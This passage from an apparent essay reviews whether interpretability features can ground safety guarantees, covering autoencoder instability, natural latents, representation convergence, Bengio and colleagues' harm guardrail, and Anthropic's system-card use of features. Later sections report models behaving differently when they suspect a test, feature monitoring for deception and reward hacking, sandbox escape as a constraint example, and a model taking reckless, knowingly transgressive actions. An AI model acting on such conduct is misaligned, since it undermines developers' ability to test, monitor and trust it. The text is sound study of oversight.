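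Autoencoders with the standard penalty agreed more than those that keep only the largest entries, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with that penalty had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, a more favourable result than the earlier ones. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the model and the autoencoders were smaller and the test compared only decoder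 vectors.

Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they are active. The unstable features' descriptions tended to be about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. An auditor could reasonably use only stable features, but a rare feature with little effect on average may still matter a great deal in the few cases where it is active, and a safety guarantee could be about those cases.

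Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to training, which can settle on any of many locally optimal solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues found another cause. The unstable features differ from run to run but lie in much the same region of activation space each time. We can locate any point on a flat field by its distances north and east of a gate, or by its distances northeast and northwest, and neither pair of axes is the correct one. Autoencoders from different runs may likewise have different axes for a region that the network does use. A map from whole regions to concepts might then be reproducible even though a map from single features is not, but someone would still have to say which concept each region represents.

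Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when the instability should disappear. An autoencoder trained on a random fraction of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it, as the total grows, under four assumptions:

- Both have the same training objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the true average.
- Training finds the best solution.
- All the best solutions contain the same features.

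The last assumption is that the features are identifiable, which the studies of seeds call into question. The theorem therefore shows that enough data will reveal a unique set of features if one exists, but it gives no reason to think one does.

In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). Only 2% of features had a close match in the reference autoencoder after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after training on 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well, and the descriptions of their features sometimes scored higher. Good reconstruction and high-scoring descriptions are therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

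### Random features and random networks

A synthetic test can show directly whether autoencoders find the right features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations with about 20 features active in each. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each input, recovered 43%. In an easier test where all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%.

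Korznikov and colleagues also made baselines for real language models by keeping parts of the autoencoder random or nearly random. In one, the feature directions stayed random and training adjusted only the rest. In another, the directions could move a little from their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's vectors stayed random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
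| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept in a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If partly random features can score 0.87, a score of 0.90 is not much evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. These results don't show that trained features are meaningless, though, because the baselines still learned a good deal. In the second baseline, directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is more than "a little".

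*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test that randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, features from random models got description scores similar to those from trained models. Since even an untrained network carries information about its input, the autoencoder may have found patterns that come from the text. A feature that responds to legal citations may be named accurately even if the network has learned nothing about law. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing results with those from an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did for Othello-GPT.

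### Selecting what the model can put into words

Researchers could also select a model's states using its ability to produce words. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its activations by a matrix that gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers, which often shows the model's eventual answer taking shape before the final layer. Extending this idea gives a rule for choosing a grounding map: a state counts as representing a concept only if the model can put that concept into words when the state is present.

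This rule is attractive because it relies on the network's own machinery for the translation, instead of an outside model that has seen a few passages. It would also exclude many features that have good descriptions but play no part in what the model can report. But a guarantee based on this rule would not cover states that have no word attached to them, such as the waves in the network that adds clock hours. The rule also doesn't distinguish belief from supposition or role play, because a model can put all three into words. And if a model has learned to act on information without ever reporting it, the rule would leave out the states an auditor most wants to find.

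### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The instability of particular features would matter less if the structure of the world tended to lead capable networks and people to the same concepts. Researchers would then only have to find those concepts in the network. This is the idea behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He proposes that most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away, that a short summary captures the details that do, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use these summaries. For a gas, the summary would include its temperature but not the position of each molecule.

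Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make this precise. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers instead of observing directly. Given two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

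Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first thousand flips and X₂ the second thousand. Anyone can work out the bias almost exactly from either half, and anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about one half from the other. The bias is therefore nearly a natural latent, and the theory allows for small errors of this kind.

The main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latent variables. If Alice's variable Λ is natural and Bob's variable M satisfies mediation, then Bob can work out Λ from M, however strange M is. In the exact case, the proof starts from the fact that mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given M. Each of them also determines Λ, so if Λ could still vary once M was known, X₁ would give information about X₂ by revealing Λ. That would contradict their independence, so M must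 determine Λ.

Natural latents provide the strongest argument that the world can fix a grounding map. Alice and Bob observe the same X₁ and X₂, so the argument doesn't depend on matching abstract patterns, which Newman showed to be too easy. If "diamond" is a natural latent for people, and a network models the same observations equally well, a translation exists.

The conditions are demanding, though, and they can favour the wrong concept. In the vault example, suppose a thief has put up a screen that shows the diamond, and let X₁ and X₂ be two halves of the footage. "The camera shows a diamond" satisfies redundancy because either half establishes it, but "the diamond is in the vault" does not, because neither half reveals whether it is. The second concept might qualify if the observations also included weight sensors under the pedestal, so the result depends on which observations someone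 chooses to include. A model's belief could be a natural latent if its answers, plans and choice of sources each revealed it, but if the model lied, its answers would not reveal the belief and redundancy would fail.

### Measuring whether models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes an empirical claim in the same spirit, proposing that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

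To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the first a set of images from Wikipedia and the second the captions. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision model placed nearest to it, and did the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average proportion of these neighbours that the two models share. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. With about a thousand images, chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with most of the differences still unexplained.

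Later studies have disagreed about how much the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They estimated the chance level by shuffling the captions and corrected for it. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

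In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question comparisons based on nearest neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours along with the collection, so the models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

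*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to criteria of different strength. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, so the same pair can pass one test and fail the other. Shi, Han and colleagues also show that correcting the best score over all pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, while the trend for fixed layers kept its direction. They therefore regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question. They think the fall that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to the size of the collection, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together and harder to rank.

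The evidence so far supports agreement between models on coarse categories, which may be enough for a map that separates animals from vehicles. But the difference between a lie and an honest mistake is much finer, and none of these studies measures whether models agree on it.

### Why similar geometry leaves reference open

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews the evidence for shared structure across a wider range of data, including speech, smells and brain recordings. Some of this evidence bears directly on the problem of permutations. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories in a vision model to ten words in a language model using only the relations within each model. There were millions of possible matchings, and the best fit was up to 100% correct. Real concepts evidently have fewer symmetries than Newman's ring of acquaintances. The method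 was less accurate when used to classify images without any labels, scoring 51.1% where chance is 10%. Koepke and colleagues object that such results do not extend to large and realistic collections.

Even a perfect match would pair two models' states without establishing what those states represent. Landau and Keren (2026) argue this in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state usually occurs when there is a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. We could say it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is always right. If two models respond to horses in poor light in the same way, their geometries match on either reading.

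The mathematical argument for convergence has the same gap. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, certain learners will represent two events as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance, as measured by log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur. If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, the value is log(0.05 / 0.01), or log 5. If each event has exactly one picture and one word, the value is the same whether the learner sees pictures or reads words, so both learners arrive at the same geometry. But that geometry depends only on how often things occur together. If "true" and "widely believed" apply to the same statements throughout the training data, they have identical values, and comparing geometries cannot show which one a state represents.

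Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does for the model and which later parts of the network use it, as functional theories of content recommend. They also take the work of Gröger and colleagues to show that the philosophical problem has practical consequences. This seems to conflate two issues. Correcting for chance helps establish whether two models agree, but the disjunction problem would remain even if they agreed perfectly.

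Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but reject the Platonic explanation. The word "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, and so do pictures of dragons, although there are no dragons for the representations to converge on. In their view, the structure comes from the people who produced the data. Things that occur together in human experience occur together in our texts and pictures, and models learn these patterns. They think this causal history could also help explain what the representations are about. If they are right, two models may agree because both learned from the same human record, including its errors, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the world.

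Matching geometries across models do not show that the models agree with people. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Several models trained on similar photographs could all learn to rely on the fingers. Their geometries would match, but calling the shared state "fish" would still be a mistake.

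To find out whether a model's concepts match ours, researchers have to compare the model with people. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues that did so with 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. Embeddings derived from two language models' judgements aligned strongly with those derived from human judgements. This is better evidence than agreement between models, but the judgements were about 1,854 objects, and people agree much more about objects than about harm or deception.

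### Concepts without a human word

All of these methods eventually need a word for each state, and some states may not have one. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should respond to this ontology mismatch by learning new concepts. They treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines. Existing words may be too vague to describe a machine's concept accurately, while a list of every activation would be too detailed to use. They therefore propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. As a first test of the second kind, they taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers.

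In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and that contained something not found in human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

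With so few participants, some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the approach offers an alternative to describing a network's states only in existing words. The grandmasters showed that they had learned something about a concept by applying it to positions they had not seen, even without a name for it. Researchers could use the same test for anyone who claims to understand a new feature.

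Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy, because the pupils' moves can be checked against AlphaZero's, which are a reliable standard. Suppose instead that a language model had a concept for a style of phrasing that makes readers more likely to agree without their noticing. People might learn to recognise the style and predict when the model would use it. But to guarantee that the model never manipulates anyone, someone would still have to decide whether the style counts as manipulation, and people who understood the concept equally well could disagree.

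## A safety proof that states its assumption about meaning

A developer can prove something about a system before anyone settles what counts as manipulation or harm, as long as the proof states its assumptions about those words. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a certain way of training an AI system is unlikely to produce one that hides danger. They list their assumptions, including one about meaning. The work is theoretical, and parts of the design exist only as lists of requirements.

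### The Predictor and its guardrail

The system, called the Scientist AI Predictor, takes a statement y and some background x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of y given x. Its target is Pₙ, the Bayesian posterior after updating on a dataset of n records. The prior gives every causal model of the world some probability. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates Pₙ without regard to the consequences of its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

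This argument concerns the probabilities that the Predictor gives to sentences, so it doesn't require anyone to read the Predictor's activations. The grounding map therefore has to connect how the Predictor uses a sentence with what people mean by it.

Ordinary text mixes facts with statements people make for many reasons, and a model trained to continue it may learn people's goals along with their knowledge. The design therefore turns every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a report of what someone said, such as that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That report is true even though the claim is false. Training also makes the Predictor estimate whether each reported claim is true, since its truth might help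 explain why people made it. A user can then ask either what people would say or what is true. In the vault example, a human simulator answers the first question and a direct translator answers the second.

Predictions can also change what they predict, as when a published forecast that a share price will fall makes it fall. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after release, it could favour a Predictor that steers the market towards its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to use a fixed dataset and to ignore the consequences of releasing the answers, although the Predictor may still learn to predict those consequences. They also express the requirement as a symmetry, meaning that exchanging futures the prior treats as equally likely must make no difference to training. In one example, a number moves up or down a line and the forecasts influence its direction.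 A Predictor with this symmetry cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides, but it could still push it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Separate code around the Predictor decides which answers to release. The designers choose a harmful event, H. Before the system releases an answer q, a guardrail asks the Predictor how probable H is if the answer goes out and how probable it is if the system stays silent. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

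Δ = log-odds of Q(H | release q) − log-odds of Q(H | withhold q)

A negative difference counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold, α, the system withholds the answer.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A Predictor that underestimated harm could let dangerous answers through its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, over the whole deployment, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this comparison come from Pₙ, not from the actual world. The main theorem limits the chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t:

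νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here νₜ is the distribution of Predictors that training might have produced by that step. The other two terms depend on sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far each Predictor is from Pₙ. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of a band. If at most one Predictor in a million were dangerous in each band at the start, and training raised that share at most a hundredfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

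The proof takes only a few lines. In every band, the dangerous share after t steps is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across the bands is too. The argument's strength therefore comes from its assumptions:

- The training loss is zero only for a Predictor that matches Pₙ exactly.
- Training never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers.
- Training raises the dangerous share of a band by a factor of C_bad at most, and never produces Predictors that had no chance of occurring at the start.
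- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band before training.
- Pₙ itself, behind the guardrail, stays within A_safe.
- Nobody engineered the prior or the data to steer the answers towards harm.

The inequality requires only the limit on how much training can raise the dangerous share. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. A search could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not confirm the claim by finding none.

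Their argument for rarity is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Causing H might take 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, because the theorem does not assume independence.

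### Where the meaning of "harm" enters

Independence is hardest to believe when the errors come from a misunderstood word. For example, if the Predictor treats "the user suffers severe harm" as true only when a clinician diagnoses the harm, and the chatbot discourages users from seeing clinicians, that one misreading could produce all 10,000 errors.

Careful wording does not prevent this, because each statement in the Predictor is the name of a yes-or-no variable, and a name does not determine what the variable tracks, as the output named "pedestrian" showed in the driving model. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but expect a variable to get its meaning from its connections with the rest of the evidence, which they call semantic anchoring. The variable for severe harm should help explain records such as clinical notes, complaints and survey answers. It should also behave consistently across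 paraphrases and translations of its statement, and in relation to statements that follow from it or contradict it. A variable with a different meaning should explain this evidence less well or need a longer description, so training should favour the intended one.

This is plausible for harms that leave many kinds of trace. People lose jobs and friendships because of undiagnosed harm, and a variable that tracked only diagnoses would not explain the records of those losses. But consistency between sentences is weak evidence, because if "harm" and "injury" both come to mean the diagnosed kind, paraphrases still match and "severe harm" still implies "harm". And if a type of harm enters the records only through diagnoses, both meanings explain the records equally well. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat adequate anchoring as an assumption that developers should test in any real system. One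 of their suggested tests uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state something as a fact or report that someone claimed it.

One way a badly anchored "harm" can affect the argument is that the Predictor may read the word differently from Pₙ. Its answers then deviate from those of Pₙ, so it may count as dangerous, and the theorem limits the chance of getting such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training favours these Predictors, because training never rewards harm. This argument is less convincing for a misread word than for scattered errors. A network that has learned the wrong sense of a word may well apply it everywhere, which would coordinate its errors without any reward for harm, and C_bad could then be large.

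Pₙ itself may also have the wrong reading, with H standing only for diagnosed harm. A Predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly would then have zero loss, but both its guardrail and the definition of a dangerous Predictor would cover only diagnosed harm. Every condition of the theorem could hold, with a tiny bound, while undiagnosed harm spread among the users. The theorem is true of whatever event H stands for, just as the proof that the car stops for pedestrians held under all 27 maps.

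Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether Pₙ recognises the relevant hazards. They address misreading in a separate argument about accuracy. That argument assumes that a Predictor with enough data and computation has "semantic coverage", meaning it does not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out.

### Keeping two readings instead of choosing one

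A Predictor with semantic coverage can remain unsure which reading is right, provided that its probabilities reflect that uncertainty. A dangerous reading then raises the estimated risk even if it is probably not the intended one.

Suppose the chatbot drafts a reply that would turn a user against doctors and friends. The probability of severe harm depends on the reading:

| Reading of "severe harm" | If the system withholds the reply | If it releases the reply |
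|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed harm only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Any severe harm, diagnosed or not | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If the Predictor gives the narrow reading 80% weight and the broad one 20%, the probability of H after release is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −2.62, an increase of 1.98. With α set at 1, the guardrail withholds the reply. If the Predictor had used only the narrow reading, the log-odds would not have risen and the guardrail would have released the reply.

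But the protection depends on the weights. If the broad reading has a weight of only 5%, the increase is 0.91 and the system sends the reply. The approach also assumes that silence is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis. A user in crisis who gets no reply would be one such case.

In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a more cautious rule. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data and one of whom is right. The others may outvote the right member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than that member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and adopts the harm estimate of the theory with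 the highest product.

To apply this rule to the chatbot, we treat each reading as a theory. With weights of 95% and 5%, the products are 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for the narrow reading and 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 for the broad one. The rule adopts the broad reading's 0.30, so the guardrail withholds the reply. If the broad reading's weight falls to 2%, the products are 0.0098 and 0.006, and the rule adopts the narrow reading's 0.01. Always adopting the worst reading would prevent this switch, but the system would rarely answer, because almost any answer is harmful under some far-fetched reading.

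Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that this rule's estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the data are independent samples from the true theory, and that this theory has some prior probability. It also assumes that no two theories give the data the same probabilities, so that enough data will favour the true one over the rest. Two readings of "harm" violate this last condition if they agree about every record and differ only about harm that nobody records. More data will then never change their relative weights. If those weights stay at 98% and 2%, the rule will keep estimating the probability of harm as 0.01, even if the true figure is 0.30. The theorem therefore does not cover readings that we cannot distinguish using the evidence, which is where caution is most needed.

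The guardrail does not protect against a harm that every reading leaves out. Bayesian updating cannot add the missing reading, because it multiplies a theory's prior probability by how well the theory predicted the data, and a prior of zero stays at zero. Suppose the designers would, on reflection, also count a user's growing dependence on the chatbot as severe harm, but neither reading includes it. A reply that only increased dependence would leave every probability in the table at 0.01, and the guardrail would release it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that if the true theory is not in the set, the posterior can concentrate on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Those theories could still be badly wrong about harm.

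The Scientist AI design tries to avoid this by making the set enormous, including causal models of any length written in natural language, mathematics or code. The true reading is then unlikely to be missing, but it may have very little weight. The prior strongly favours short descriptions. In the usual version of such a prior, each extra bit halves the weight, so a reading that took ten more bits to specify would start with about a thousandth of its rival's weight. In the chatbot example, the cautious rule needs the broad reading to have at least 3% of the weight.

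### Specifications written in terms of a world model

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues base their approach on guaranteed safe AI, a programme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification, written in the world model's terms, states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. The AI system can remain uninterpretable. What the words in the guarantee mean then depends on the world model and the specification, which people may be able to read, rather than on the network's activations.

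This can be an improvement. In the driving example, the proof took its definition of "pedestrian" from a trained detector. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. The specification might be that the car never hits a person in the world model, and the detector would be treated as a component that can fail. The world model then has to represent people correctly.

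"Harm" is harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate because people disagree in some cases about whether someone was harmed. A specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since the effects of advice depend on so many facts. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid the need for such a model, but would need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs.

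"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of producing a specification from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where it encodes everything people might want in every context. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but uninterpreted neural networks connect some of its terms to physical states. Those networks are grounding maps that nobody has checked, so a proof at this level could depend on a reasoning shortcut. Learning the specification from data about people's preferences may not help, because most sources of this data fit several reward functions, no matter how much data is collected.

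Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications at once and having AI systems generate cases in which two candidates give different results. For the chatbot, such a case might be a user who is badly harmed but never sees a clinician. The designers could then say whether they meant to include that user, which would be more informative than more records on which both readings agree.

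Stating the world model explicitly also lets developers account for some of its errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, that is about 37%. This calculation doesn't cover a misread specification, because the proof would then be about the wrong property even if the world model made no errors.

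### Constraints that the data may not determine

In the preprint *The Off-Support Barrier*, Watanabe (2026) argues that the usual ingredients of a learning problem do not determine whether a model meets a safety constraint. The paper's example is that an agent must not escape its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Two settings of a network's weights may give the same outputs on every input the data distribution can produce but different outputs elsewhere, and one may satisfy the constraint while the other violates it. Both fit the data equally well, so only a prior could favour the safe one, and designing that prior would require already knowing how to tell the two apart. Watanabe adds that only new kinds of input can help, and that showing the network rare examples more often cannot.

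The preprint only sketches the proof. As with Santos-Grueiro's theorem about behavioural tests, the conclusion follows mostly from the assumptions. Here, the assumptions are that the constraint depends on inputs outside the data and that the network's behaviour can vary on those inputs. The proof shows that an unsafe setting exists, but not that training is likely to find it. The claim about rare examples applies to settings that match exactly on everything the data could contain. With limited data, repeating rare examples can change what a network learns.

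If Watanabe is right, the Scientist AI design also needs an assumption about how the meaning of "harm" extends from recorded cases to new ones. Bengio and colleagues require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. That is a reasonable assumption about physics, and it may be enough to predict what a new form of persuasion would do to people, but it does not determine whether the result counts as harm.

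Watanabe recommends using training for loosely defined aims, such as avoiding deception, and using the surrounding system to enforce precise constraints, such as blocking outbound network connections. Verification can work once someone has specified a constraint and the inputs it must cover. In one small test, a network was unsafe if its output could exceed zero anywhere in a given region. The first calculation showed only that the maximum was between −0.05 and 0.99, but dividing the region into 31 boxes showed that the output stayed below zero. Watanabe acknowledges that verification does not reveal which constraint matters. Dalrymple and colleagues also see early opportunities in narrow properties, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. People can agree on what such a property means much more easily than on what "harm" means, but it covers only a small part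 of what they want to prevent.

### What a proof gains from an explicit assumption

Stating the assumption about meaning lets people dispute it separately from the mathematics. A critic can accept the bound on dangerous Predictors but object that "severe harm" may have come to mean diagnosed harm, and developers can test that without revisiting the proof. The theorem covers any event H, so someone who objects to the designers' choice can substitute another, but they would have to argue again that R_shell and C_bad are small. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to other safety-critical industries, where developers must state every assumption behind their risk estimates and regulators can challenge them.

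The bound does not include the chance that the assumption about meaning is false. Suppose the bound is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that Pₙ assigns the wrong meaning to "harm". The chance of getting a Predictor that is dangerous in the intended sense could then be just over 10%, and reducing the bound to 1 in a billion would barely change it. Tests of anchoring could lower the 10%, but they require cases where people already know whether harm occurred.

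People also still have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision, and say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. In one of their examples, H is the event that the system's actions "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, so someone has to decide how large a reduction is meaningful. They also limit their claims about accuracy to statements that are definitely true or false. In a borderline case, "this user was harmed" may be neither. The evidence would then contain no correct reading, and the designers would have to decide where to draw the line.

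## Who chooses the map in today's system cards and audits

For AI systems in use today, it is mostly the developers' own staff who decide what counts as deception or harm. Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Most of these tests concern behaviour, but Anthropic also uses evidence from inside the model. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, lists sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles and attribution graphs among the tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Attribution graphs trace how features influence each other on the way to an answer.

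The concept of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, recurs in these cards. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than after release. Anthropic gave the subject its own section in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and investigated it again for Claude Opus 4.5. Models do not always mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, so researchers have reason to look for that suspicion in the activations.

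### Suppressing "evaluation awareness"

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found features in the activations that correlated with evaluation awareness, and suppressed them during automated behavioural audits to see how the model would act if it did not suspect a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, the instructions a deployer puts at the start of the model's context. Results on other evaluations changed little.

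Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave well partly because it suspects a test, in which case it may help with misuse more often after release than in testing. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users.

These explanations give the same features two different labels. Suppose the model cooperated with 2% of harmful requests in ordinary tests and with 5% when researchers suppressed the features. (These figures are invented.) Both labels fit this result, but they predict different behavior after release. If the features represent "this is a test", they should be inactive then, and the model should cooperate with about 5% of harmful requests. If they represent something closer to "this request looks suspicious", they should still be active when a real user asks for something harmful, and the rate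 should stay near 2%.

Mowshowitz says the second explanation should not be very difficult to test. One way would be to check whether the features are active when real users make harmful requests. Anthropic has the data for this, but an outside evaluator probably doesn't.

Another result makes the label harder to trust. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that steering reduced how often the model voiced awareness of being tested but had little effect on unvoiced awareness. Researchers need a second method to detect unvoiced awareness. If both measures tracked the same thing, suppressing the features should have reduced both. Either the suppressed features are only part of the model's awareness, or one of the measures tracks something else. If they are only part of it, the modest increase in misaligned behaviour may understate how much the model's good behaviour depends on suspecting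 a test.

### Watching for "deception" during training

Anthropic used features to monitor a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an independent summary of part of the system card, an automated pipeline identified sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (earning the training reward without doing the intended task). The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and flagged some of them.

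A monitor like this can cover far more transcripts than people could read, and it can catch a problem months before release. How much it supports a guarantee depends on how people check the transcripts it does not flag. Suppose a pipeline samples 10,000 transcripts and flags 100, and reviewers agree that 60 of those contain deception. This shows that most flags are correct, but not how much deception the pipeline missed. If the reviewers also read 495 of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts and find deception in 5, then the pipeline probably missed about 100 deceptive transcripts and caught 60 out of roughly 160.

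The reviewers in this example have to recognise deception from the text, so they compare the feature with their own concept of deception. They would probably agree that a model was deceptive if it fabricated test results, but they might disagree about one that left an embarrassing error out of a summary.

Anthropic also uses internal evidence to make a claim about what a model knows in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This matters for a guarantee because knowingly breaking rules is a different problem from misunderstanding them. But as Chalmers's distinction between propositions and attitudes implies, a feature for rule-breaking could be active because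 the model believes it is breaking a rule or because it is considering whether it might be, and only the belief would count as awareness in the sense a guarantee would need.

### Who made the four decisions

Anthropic made all four decisions about the map in the first two cases, although it delegated part of the work to software.

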